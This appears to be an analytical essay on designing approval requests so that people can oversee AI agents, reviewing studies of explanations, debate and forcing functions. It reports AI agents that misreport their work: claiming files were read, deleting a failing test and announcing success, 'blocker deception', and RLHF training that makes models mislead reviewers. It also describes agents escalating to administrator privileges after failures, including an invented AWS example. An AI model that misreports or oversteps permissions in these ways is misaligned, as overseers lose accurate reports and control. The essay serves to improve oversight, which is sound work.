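Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested two-sided explanations from a modern language model in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High school graduates judged an AI's answers to eight math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

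Participants saw the answer alone or with an explanation of why it was right, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, or a two-sided explanation. Each format had 25 participants.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% |
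| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% |

(Some of the published accuracy figures differ slightly from what the acceptance rates imply.)

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 40.9% for the two-sided one, which makes the formats look nearly the same. But people also accepted fewer answers overall with the two-sided explanation (57.3%, compared with 66.0%). Since half of all the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted was

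$$\frac{0.660 \times 0.439}{0.5} \approx 58\% \quad \text{(one-sided)} \qquad \frac{0.573 \times 0.409}{0.5} \approx 47\% \quad \text{(two-sided)}$$

This corresponds to the unsafe approval rate, and a drop of 11 points would be well worth having.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results don't support such a strong claim. The full reasoning trace had the same accuracy and the same gap as the two-sided explanation. The reasoning summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did.

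The samples are also small. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per format, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point drop runs from roughly a 25-point drop to a 3-point rise. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats each person's four judgments as independent. The 7-point drop relative to the answer alone is even less certain.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that two-sided explanations made people more cautious than reasoning traces did, but no better at judging. People shown two-sided explanations accepted about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and about 7 fewer of every 100 right ones. This is worthwhile when half the answers are wrong. But if the same rates applied to 1,000 approval requests, 10 of them bad, the two-sided format would prevent less than one bad approval and block about 72 good actions. A bad approval would have to do about 100 times as much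 harm as a wrongful denial to justify using it. Two-sided explanations therefore make more sense for close decisions, where a much larger share of requests may be bad.

The effect may also depend on what the reviewer knows. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 64% with the two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 62% with the explanation and 80% without it. Few people were that sure, so the second difference could be due to chance, but a doubtful objection could plausibly lead an expert to abandon a correct judgment.

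### Objections with nothing behind them

One of the problems was to evaluate an integral, and the AI's answer was correct. The two-sided explanation still included a case against it, because the researchers had told the model to give reasons on both sides, in up to 250 words each. The model wrote that a symmetry rule "might be misapplied", that a sign error in a later step would change the result, and that software might miscalculate part of it. These errors are possible in almost any such calculation, and the model didn't identify any in this one.

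An objection is informative only if it is more likely to appear when the action is bad. A model can write "the backup might be corrupt" about any deletion, so the reviewer learns nothing from it. But the model could truthfully write "the last three backup tests failed" only if something was wrong. Reviewers who see uninformative objections can end up denying sound actions or, as with any repeated warning, learn to skip the section.

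Giving both sides equal space can also mislead. In the experiment, half the answers were wrong, so two equally long arguments gave roughly the right impression of the odds. Most real approval requests are fine, so the same format would make a routine action look as likely to be wrong as right.

A better rule is that each objection must cite a recorded fact or name a specific check that nobody has made, and state how it would change the decision. If there is no such objection, the field can read "No specific objection found", followed by what the agent or a second model checked. The prompt should explicitly allow this, because a model required to write 250 words will write them even if it has found no real objection. Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing this rule with the version that left out the counter-argument when the AI was confident, but it did not clearly improve accuracy.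 The main reason for the rule is therefore to avoid the harm that empty objections could do.

### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

An agent that has chosen an action may not be the best one to argue against it. One alternative is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to spot a bad argument without being able to solve the problem. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for one answer while the judge questions it.

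*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment. It used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of people who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

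The evidence for debate is weaker than those figures make it appear. The people who read a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. They finished 9 points above the people with an adviser, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points, based on group sizes of about 92 and 80 inferred from the published percentages. The adviser also had to argue for the wrong statement half the time. An agent that is usually right would be a much better adviser, so the experiment is more relevant to protecting people from a misleading agent than to everyday approvals.

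Carro and colleagues also checked whether people who had read a debate did better on a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. The share who were right rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the change was far from statistically significant. Combining several people's answers by a weighted vote gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% beforehand. When a decision is important enough to involve several reviewers, it may be worth having each of them answer separately and then combining their answers.

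Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help judges who lacked full access to the source text. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a benefit in a more interactive setting, where both debaters could cite reference sources and people could question either debater.

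Approving an agent's action resembles the setting with the hidden text, since the agent has read files and logs that the reviewer hasn't. This gives some reason to expect debate to help, provided that the reviewer can open whatever the two sides quote. Debate is less clearly helpful for an automated check. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

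In their experiments, Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favor the second speaker when that speaker has seen the first one's argument. Software that writes a two-sided request should likewise generate each case without using the other as input. The request can still keep its sections in a fixed order.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. An agent that believes its action is right will therefore probably write weak objections to it. This is a reason to have a different model write the objections, preferably one from another developer, which may be less likely to share the agent's mistakes.

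A full debate of this kind can run to 600 words, which would take an average reader two or three minutes. That is several times as long as people spent on a decision with Hossain and colleagues' consequence-based screen. Debate is therefore too slow for ordinary requests, but it could suit a plan for a week's work or an irreversible action.

### Seeing the recommendation before or after the evidence

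Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Experience reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

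A recommendation that influences the reviewer also makes the reviewer's agreement less informative. Suppose an agent's proposals are right 90% of the time, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the recommendation would judge 80% of them correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the agent's. The two would disagree on 26 of every 100 requests, including 8 of the 10 where the agent is wrong. A second look at the disagreements could catch most of the agent's mistakes. If the reviewer sees the recommendation first and tends to go along with it, they will disagree less often, and more of the agent's mistakes will be in cases where they agree.

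Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs intended to make people think before accepting advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. One asked people to decide first and then let them revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another showed the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

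| Condition | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | (no advice) |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these items than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the suggestion appeared immediately, so people must have lost some accuracy when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, the designs would increase the number of correct decisions only if more than about a fifth of the AI's suggestions were wrong. They could still be worthwhile for rarer errors if those errors did enough damage.

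The designs have other drawbacks. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 requests a day would take 50 minutes. People rated the systems with forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted these systems slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs that gave advice, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the advice was wrong.

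Later tests of similar ideas have been less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested requiring people to answer questions about AI-written plans, which are close to what an agent might ask a person to approve. 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error in the plan. One group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

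People missed the fewest errors with the question about assumptions and the most with the what-if question, a significant difference. But neither question did significantly better or worse than no question, and asking both didn't help. The paper's analyses also conflict on how accurate people's feedback was. People who answered the question about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the simple comparison, but they had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people with no question in the adjusted analysis. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful than the question about assumptions, although it did worse.

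In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. People with no protection followed the recommendations it steered them toward 72% of the time. A warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other rates. With 30 people in each group, the study can't show that writing a reply did harm, but it gives no reason to require one.

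Other reports describe similar findings. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing functions can worsen automation bias. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but did not make their reliance more appropriate overall.

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this on shortest-path puzzles and text correction, and found that partial explanations reduced overreliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduced it less than full explanations did. The technique would be a poor fit for approval requests in any case, because missing facts are the hardest for reviewers to notice.

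### Adapting these designs to approvals

A reviewer needs to know what action the agent proposes in order to judge it. But software can hold back the agent's recommendation and arguments until the reviewer has read the facts. The screen would first show the action, its consequences, the evidence and any specific objections, and then the agent's case in favor.

For most requests, the case for the action could sit behind a button. Few people will click it, just as few open citations, but that does little harm here because the facts are already on the screen. Objections should be visible without a click, because a reviewer who is inclined to approve has little reason to look for them.

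Requiring reviewers to answer a question before they see the recommendation takes more effort, so this design should be reserved for decisions with serious consequences where the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. The question should be about the decision itself, such as "Does the auditor need individual invoice rows?", which only the reviewer may be able to answer. People are likely to say yes automatically to a general question like "Have you considered the risks?" A delay on the approve button is the least attractive of the three designs. It adds the same wait to every request and gives people nothing to do, and Buçinca and colleagues found no sign that it worked better than the others.

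Users' ratings are also a poor guide to how well these formats work. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rated one-sided explanations as helpful 83% of the time and two-sided ones 72% of the time, but they accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with being right 67% of the time when they found it unhelpful.

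### Alternatives, including doing nothing

An approval request should list alternatives to the agent's plan, because a yes-or-no question can make giving up on the task look like the only other choice. Usually the agent could also do something smaller, wait, or act in a way the user can reverse. None of these experiments tested a list of alternatives in an approval request, so this advice rests on reasoning. The list should include alternatives that a sensible person might choose given the facts. It should leave out foolish options, which take time to read and make the agent's preferred option look better by comparison.

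The options should always include doing nothing, with a statement of its consequences. Otherwise, the reviewer has to guess what harm a denial would do. Some reviewers will assume it would do none, and others will approve because they fear holding up the work. If waiting makes things worse, the request should give the deadline and its source, since it is easy to rush someone by saying "this must happen today."

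Suppose an agent is managing a business trip and wants to move a Friday morning flight to Thursday evening because of a snow forecast. The traveler has a meeting at noon on Friday. The agent could first show these options, with no mark on the one it prefers (the details are invented):

| Option | What would happen | Extra cost | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Thursday evening | Arrives before the snow is due | \$180 for the change and \$140 for a hotel | No refund on the change fee |
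| Do nothing | Arrives at 9:30 on Friday if the flight runs; the airline canceled 4 of the last 10 flights on this route in similar snow | None | Yes, while the Thursday flight has seats (7 left) |
| Decide on Wednesday night | The next detailed forecast will be out by then | The fare may rise | Yes |

Below the table, the case against moving the flight would have one entry: "The airline waived its change fee in each of the last three snowstorms. It hasn't announced a waiver for this one." This is specific and gives the traveler a reason to wait. "The Thursday flight might also be delayed" would belong there only if the agent had found evidence for it, such as a poor on-time record for that flight.

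After the traveler picks an option, the screen shows that the agent recommends moving the flight now because a 40% chance of missing the meeting seems worse than spending \$320. If the traveler picked the same option, one more click confirms it. If the traveler chose to wait, the recommendation shows where they and the agent disagree. The agent has assumed that missing the meeting would be a serious problem, and the traveler may know that half the people are joining by video.

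## Guarding against an agent that leaves things out or misreports

The traveler choosing between flights can decide sensibly only if the table of options is accurate and complete. If the agent had left out a fee waiver the airline announced that morning, the request would have looked just as balanced.

### Four ways a request can mislead

Suppose an agent has moved a clinic's 5,000 patient records to a new system and asks for permission to delete the old copy (the details are invented). It copied 4,940 records and failed on 60. When it compared the two copies, the names and phone numbers matched, but some appointment dates didn't. Its request could mislead the clinic's manager in four ways:

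| Route | Sentence in the request | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The agent copied 4,940 records to the new system." | No mention of the 60 failures |
| Selective evidence | "Names and phone numbers match in both copies." | No mention of the dates that differ |
| False statement about the work | "The agent copied all 5,000 records." | It copied 4,940 |
| Framing | "The transfer was 98.8% successful." | True, but so is "the deletion will destroy the only copy of 60 patients' records" |

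Selective evidence is a kind of omission, but it belongs in its own row because seeing true facts can lead the manager to stop looking.

An agent can leave things out or misreport without intending to mislead. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a coding agent's report as a plausible account of what probably happened, which the model writes in the same way as everything else. Most transfers copy every record, so a model is likely to write "copied all 5,000 records" even when that is false.

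The manager would lose the same 60 records whether the agent misreported deliberately or by accident. Intent matters more to whoever designs the checks, because a check that catches accidental errors may fail against an agent that has learned where people don't look.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

The largest count of such errors comes from software. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 code changes from the same collection that Watanabe and colleagues used. It scored how well each change's description fitted the code by comparing the description's length with the amount of code changed, the kinds of file it mentioned with those the agent edited, and its language with the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were seriously inconsistent with the code.

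The score is crude. On 600 changes that the researchers labeled by hand, 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches, and it found only 55% of all real mismatches. Correcting for both errors would put the true mismatch rate at about 2.4%, but this is a rough estimate because the 600 changes weren't a simple random sample.

The researchers also sorted 432 partial or serious mismatches by type. In 45% of them, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. In another 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% it contained generic or unfinished text.

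Projects accepted 28.3% of the changes with seriously mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the rest. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers see through most false descriptions, but the figures for each agent suggest otherwise:

| Agent | Mismatched descriptions | Accepted when mismatched | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
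| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot produced more than half of the mismatches, and projects accepted only 8 of its 234. Excluding Copilot's changes, projects accepted 62% of the mismatched changes and 82% of the others. Many of Copilot's cases were probably unfinished drafts with little or no code to accept. In about three quarters of its mismatches, Copilot claimed work it hadn't done. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it".

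A rejection also doesn't prove that anyone noticed the mismatch. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read through 353 rejected changes by coding agents. Only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31% had ended for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% gave no visible reason. (Nor is every acceptance a mistake, since the code can be good even if the description is wrong.)

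An obviously bad description is a good reason for a reviewer to reject or investigate a change, but an ordinary-looking one is weak evidence that the change is sound. The score can't detect subtle mismatches, which are also the ones a busy reviewer is least likely to find. For example, if a description claims that new tests cover refunds, but the agent edited a test file unrelated to refunds, the description and the change still appear to match.

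### Work the agent didn't do

Comparing an agent's report with a full record of its steps reveals more of these problems. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on reviewing collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything, so just over half of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in the runs with misleading reports as in the runs where they opened every file. Letting agents divide the work among subagents increased the number of files opened but didn't fix the reports.

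The rate in everyday use seems to be much lower, at least for serious cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the research organization Transluce, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted a failing one, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the first counted any unmentioned gap in a long reading task, while this one counted only severe cases across all kinds of work. Reading 300 contracts is probably closer to the first study's task.

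More capable models don't necessarily report more fully. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. So the models could often have reported the obstacle, and whether they did depended partly on the developer's instructions.

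### How training on approval can reward convincing errors

Developers often train models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to score well. If approvals of an agent's requests serve as the ratings, training will favor whatever raises the approval rate:

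$$\text{approval rate} = q\,a_L + (1-q)\,a_U$$

Here *q* is the share of proposed actions that are right, *a*<sub>L</sub> is the legitimate approval rate and *a*<sub>U</sub> is the unsafe approval rate. Training can raise the total by making more actions right, which is what the developer wants, or by making the wrong ones more convincing.

Suppose 90% of an agent's proposals are right, and reviewers approve 91.7% of the right ones and 55.0% of the wrong ones, the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for a conventional prompt. The overall approval rate is 88.0%. If the agent halves its errors, the rate rises to 89.9%. If it makes just as many errors but reviewers approve 75% of them, the rate rises to 90.0%. Training on approval alone would reward the second change slightly more than the first.

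This comparison reverses with the rates for the consequence-based screen. Halving the errors would add 3.1 points to the approval rate instead of 1.8, while a 20-point rise in unsafe approvals would still add only 2.0. A format that helps reviewers tell good actions from bad ones therefore also makes their approvals a better training signal.

The best-known experiment on this problem is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

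| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their outputs. The judges made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

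Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how far these numbers apply to ordinary training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories the questions were about. The model being trained received only a short opening excerpt from each story, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. Neither model had much chance of learning which answers were true, but the reward model could still favor answers that sounded good.

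Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model with room for the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but put the missing-story problems back, accuracy barely improved, whereas in their rerun of the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming task, so nobody knows how much of the effect on people would remain. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions.

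The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of what standard training does to a model, but they are better evidence of what happens when the reward model can't see the facts. The correction supports this, since accuracy improved most when both models had the story. A reviewer who sees only an agent's argument for an action is in much the same position as the reward model. Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvals can be part of training only if developers check them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

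### Applications heard without an opponent

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. In an ordinary case, each lawyer can leave the other side to bring up inconvenient facts. But judges hear some requests, such as those for a search warrant or an emergency order, without the other side present. An approval request is usually like this too, because the agent describes the action and nobody argues against it.

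When only one side appears before a judge, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) requires that side's lawyer to disclose every material fact they know that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt their own case. English law also requires applicants to disclose what they would have learned by making proper inquiries, and a court can cancel an order if they left out something important, even innocently.

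An agent that skips 20 files doesn't know about any defects in them, so a rule that only requires it to disclose facts it knows wouldn't cover those defects. The agent should at least have to disclose that it didn't open the files.

People who are required to disclose evidence can still leave things out, even when they must document their claims. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears only the government's side when it considers requests for secret surveillance. Since 2001, the FBI has required its agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. In *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019), the Justice Department's inspector general examined the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and found 17 significant errors and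 omissions, 7 in the first application and 10 more in the three renewals.

Most of the errors were omissions. The applications didn't mention that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about his earlier dealings with Russian intelligence officers, some of which the FBI was treating as suspicious. They also quoted remarks by Page that fitted the FBI's theory and left out remarks that didn't. And they overstated how much of an important source's earlier reporting the FBI had corroborated.

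The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead the court, but wasn't satisfied with their explanations. One FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

The fact file failed partly because people didn't use it properly. When the inspector general looked at 29 other applications in 2020, the FBI couldn't find the file for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, though the Justice Department later judged only a few of the errors to be material. The file's design was also flawed because it made agents start from each statement and look for a document to support it, so they might never come across a document that contradicted the application. After the 2019 review, the FBI began requiring agents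 to confirm that they had passed on anything that might cast doubt on the case.

An approval request with perfect citations can have the same flaw. Every sentence about the clinic's records could link to a genuine log entry, and the manager still wouldn't learn about the 60 failures.

### Safeguards and what gets past them

Taking facts from recorded evidence, as the ledger built by Hossain and colleagues does, is the most direct protection against false statements, but it works only if the software records the right thing. Leth's website had a feature that notified search engines about changed pages and reported how many pages it had submitted. The count was accurate, but the search service was rejecting every submission. Leth later found the same kind of error in three features from a single quarter. For the clinic, the software should count the records that now exist in the new system,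 because a count of the agent's copy commands would have been 5,000 even if some copies failed. The record also has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, as the altered email illustrates.

Recorded facts can still be incomplete, and people are poor at noticing what isn't there. A request should therefore have compulsory fields for failures and contrary evidence:

- Failed or skipped: 60 of 5,000 records
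- Evidence against the action: appointment dates differ in 112 records
- Not checked: whether the new system's backups work

Software can fill in most of the first field by listing every error, skipped item and unopened file in the log. This is more reliable than asking the agent, although OpenAI's result with Codex suggests that asking helps too. The second field depends more on judgment. An agent may fill it with trivial points or write "none" every time, so the software should reject "none" if the log contains an unresolved error. An agent can also open a file and ignore its contents, which even a full list of opened files would not show.

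These fields also reduce the effect of framing. If the request always gives both counts, 4,940 copied and 60 not copied, it matters less whether the agent calls the transfer 98.8% successful.

A separate system can then compare the description with the action. It should look for a logged event that supports each claim in the description, which can expose claims about work the agent never did. It should also search the log for errors, changes and contrary results that the description doesn't mention. The FBI's fact file covered only the first check.

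Such a system needs testing before anyone relies on it. Gong and colleagues tried a small language model that compared the meaning of each description with the code. It flagged 60% of all changes, and in the hand-labeled sample only 8% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches, so a reviewer would soon ignore it. Their simpler score raised far fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the mismatches, so the screen shouldn't show "description verified" just because a similar checker gave no warning.

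Random audits can find some of what the checker misses. An auditor picks past requests at random and compares each one with the full log and with what happened afterwards. The choice has to be random because a misleading request often looks no different from an honest one. The sample also has to be large enough. If 1.7% of descriptions are seriously wrong, an audit of 20 has only a 29% chance of finding at least one, and an audit of 100 has an 82% chance. These figures optimistically assume that the auditor recognizes every mismatch.

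Audits come too late for the action in question, but they can show which agents and tasks need closer review. An organization could also apply the English rule and withdraw any standing permission it granted in response to a request with a serious omission. Mitchell and colleagues suggest another kind of test, giving the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarizing a deleted file. An honest agent reports that the file is missing. This test is easy to run and score, but an agent that reports honestly on an obvious test may not do so in the middle of a long job.

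The remaining safeguard is not to reward the agent in training for approval alone. The reward should depend on whether the action turned out to be right and whether the request described it accurately. Checking both takes far more work than counting approvals. Penalizing the misreports that audits find may also lead training to favor misreports that audits miss. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure how honest the agent's reports are.

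An agent should also get credit for reporting failures honestly. If the agent tells the clinic's manager about the 60 missing records, the manager will probably refuse to delete the old copy. A system that scores the refusal as a failure would teach the agent to leave such problems out of its next report.

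## A complete approval request, worked through

An honest request can still fail if the important fact is at the bottom of a long screen, so the order and length of the whole request matter as well as each part. Anthropic describes a suitable case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a cloud role with "full administrative control at the account root". Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. Claude then either found a safer way or checked with the user. (Anthropic reports this about three incidents together and doesn't specify which happened here.)

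Anthropic doesn't name the cloud provider, the command or the reason for Claude's choice, so the rest of this example is invented, except for the facts about AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which come from its documentation. The owner of a small company tells an agent, "Give Dana in finance read-only access to our AWS bills." The agent creates a role, which is a set of permissions Dana can use, and attaches AWS's read-only billing policy to it. It tests the role by opening the billing page and gets an "access denied" message. It concludes that the policy is too narrow and decides to attach an administrator policy as well.

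Agents do react to failures in this way. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that a wide range of leading models chose or switched to more powerful tools when weaker ones would have done the job, including after temporary failures. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling a model to use the least powerful tool helped only a little once failures accumulated, and that labeling each tool with its privilege level helped more but often only delayed the switch. *CloudFix* (2025) describes human administrators doing the same thing, granting overly broad permissions to avoid denials and narrowing them afterwards.

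### What the policies permit

AWS has several ready-made policies that an agent might choose for this task:

| Policy | What it permits |
|---|---|
| AWSBillingReadOnlyAccess | Viewing bills and related records, including invoices, payment methods and tax registrations |
| Billing | Managing bills, budgets and payment methods, and authorizing payments |
| ReadOnlyAccess | Viewing every resource in the account, including the data in storage and database tables |
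| AdministratorAccess | Every action on every service and resource in the account, including giving permissions to others |

AWS lists 75 permissions in the first policy, all for viewing. The next two have misleading names. AWS describes "Billing" as a policy for people who manage payments, and "ReadOnlyAccess" would let Dana read the customer database. A reviewer who saw only the names could easily approve either one for this task.

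Google Cloud makes a similar distinction. According to its *Cloud Billing access control and permissions*, a Billing Account Viewer can see costs and payments, while a Billing Account Administrator can also edit payment methods and manage other people's roles on the account.

The "access denied" message has another possible cause. According to AWS's *Overview of managing access permissions*, roles can't open the billing pages by default, even if they have administrator access. Someone has to sign in as the root user, the original login with complete control of the account, and switch on the "Activate IAM Access" setting. In this example the setting is off. The read-only policy was fine, and the administrator policy would have given Dana control of the whole account but still no access to the billing page.

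### Three versions of the request

The bare command looks like this:

```
aws iam attach-role-policy --role-name finance-billing
  --policy-arn arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess
```

An agent could instead write a fluent paragraph recommending approval:

> The billing role for finance is nearly ready. Testing showed that the standard billing policy is too restrictive, so the agent recommends AWS's own administrator policy, which is widely used and covers every billing page. The change is quick and fully reversible, and approving it now will give finance reliable access today.

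The third version is a structured form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| You asked | "Give Dana in finance read-only access to our AWS bills." |
| Exact action | Attach the AdministratorAccess policy to Dana's role, finance-billing, in the company's live AWS account |
| Consequence | Dana will be able to change or delete anything the company keeps on AWS, including the customer database, and give other people the same access |
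| Can you undo it? | You can remove the policy within minutes. That won't bring back deleted data or cancel access Dana has given to others. |
| Strongest objection | This may not solve the problem. While the account's "Activate IAM Access" setting is off, even an administrator role can't open the billing pages. |
| Narrower alternative | Keep the read-only billing policy and check that setting |
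| Your decision | (a) Use the alternative; (b) approve administrator access; (c) do nothing, so Dana keeps asking you for the figures; (d) deny, and rule out administrator access for this task |
| Sources | What the policy permits: AWS's documentation, opened today. "Access denied": software log of one test. The read-only policy being too narrow: no source, the agent's inference. |
| Assumptions | The read-only policy caused the failure. Dana needs the billing web pages, not just the figures. |
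| Not checked | Whether the setting is on. Whether the role can get the figures through AWS's programming interface. |
| Chance and size of harm | About 0.5% a year that someone misuses the role (3 cases in 600 role-years); a loss of about \$400,000 |

Nobody has tested this exact form. The first three fields follow the design rules that Hossain and colleagues tested together, and the rest are a best guess based on evidence from other tasks.

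### Filling in the fields

Software should fill in the first three fields, because they expose the mismatch even if the agent has misunderstood the problem. The software can copy the user's words from the original message and the action from the recorded tool call. Somebody has to write a plain description of each common policy in advance for the consequence statement. If the agent wrote the statement, it could describe "AdministratorAccess" as "full billing access".

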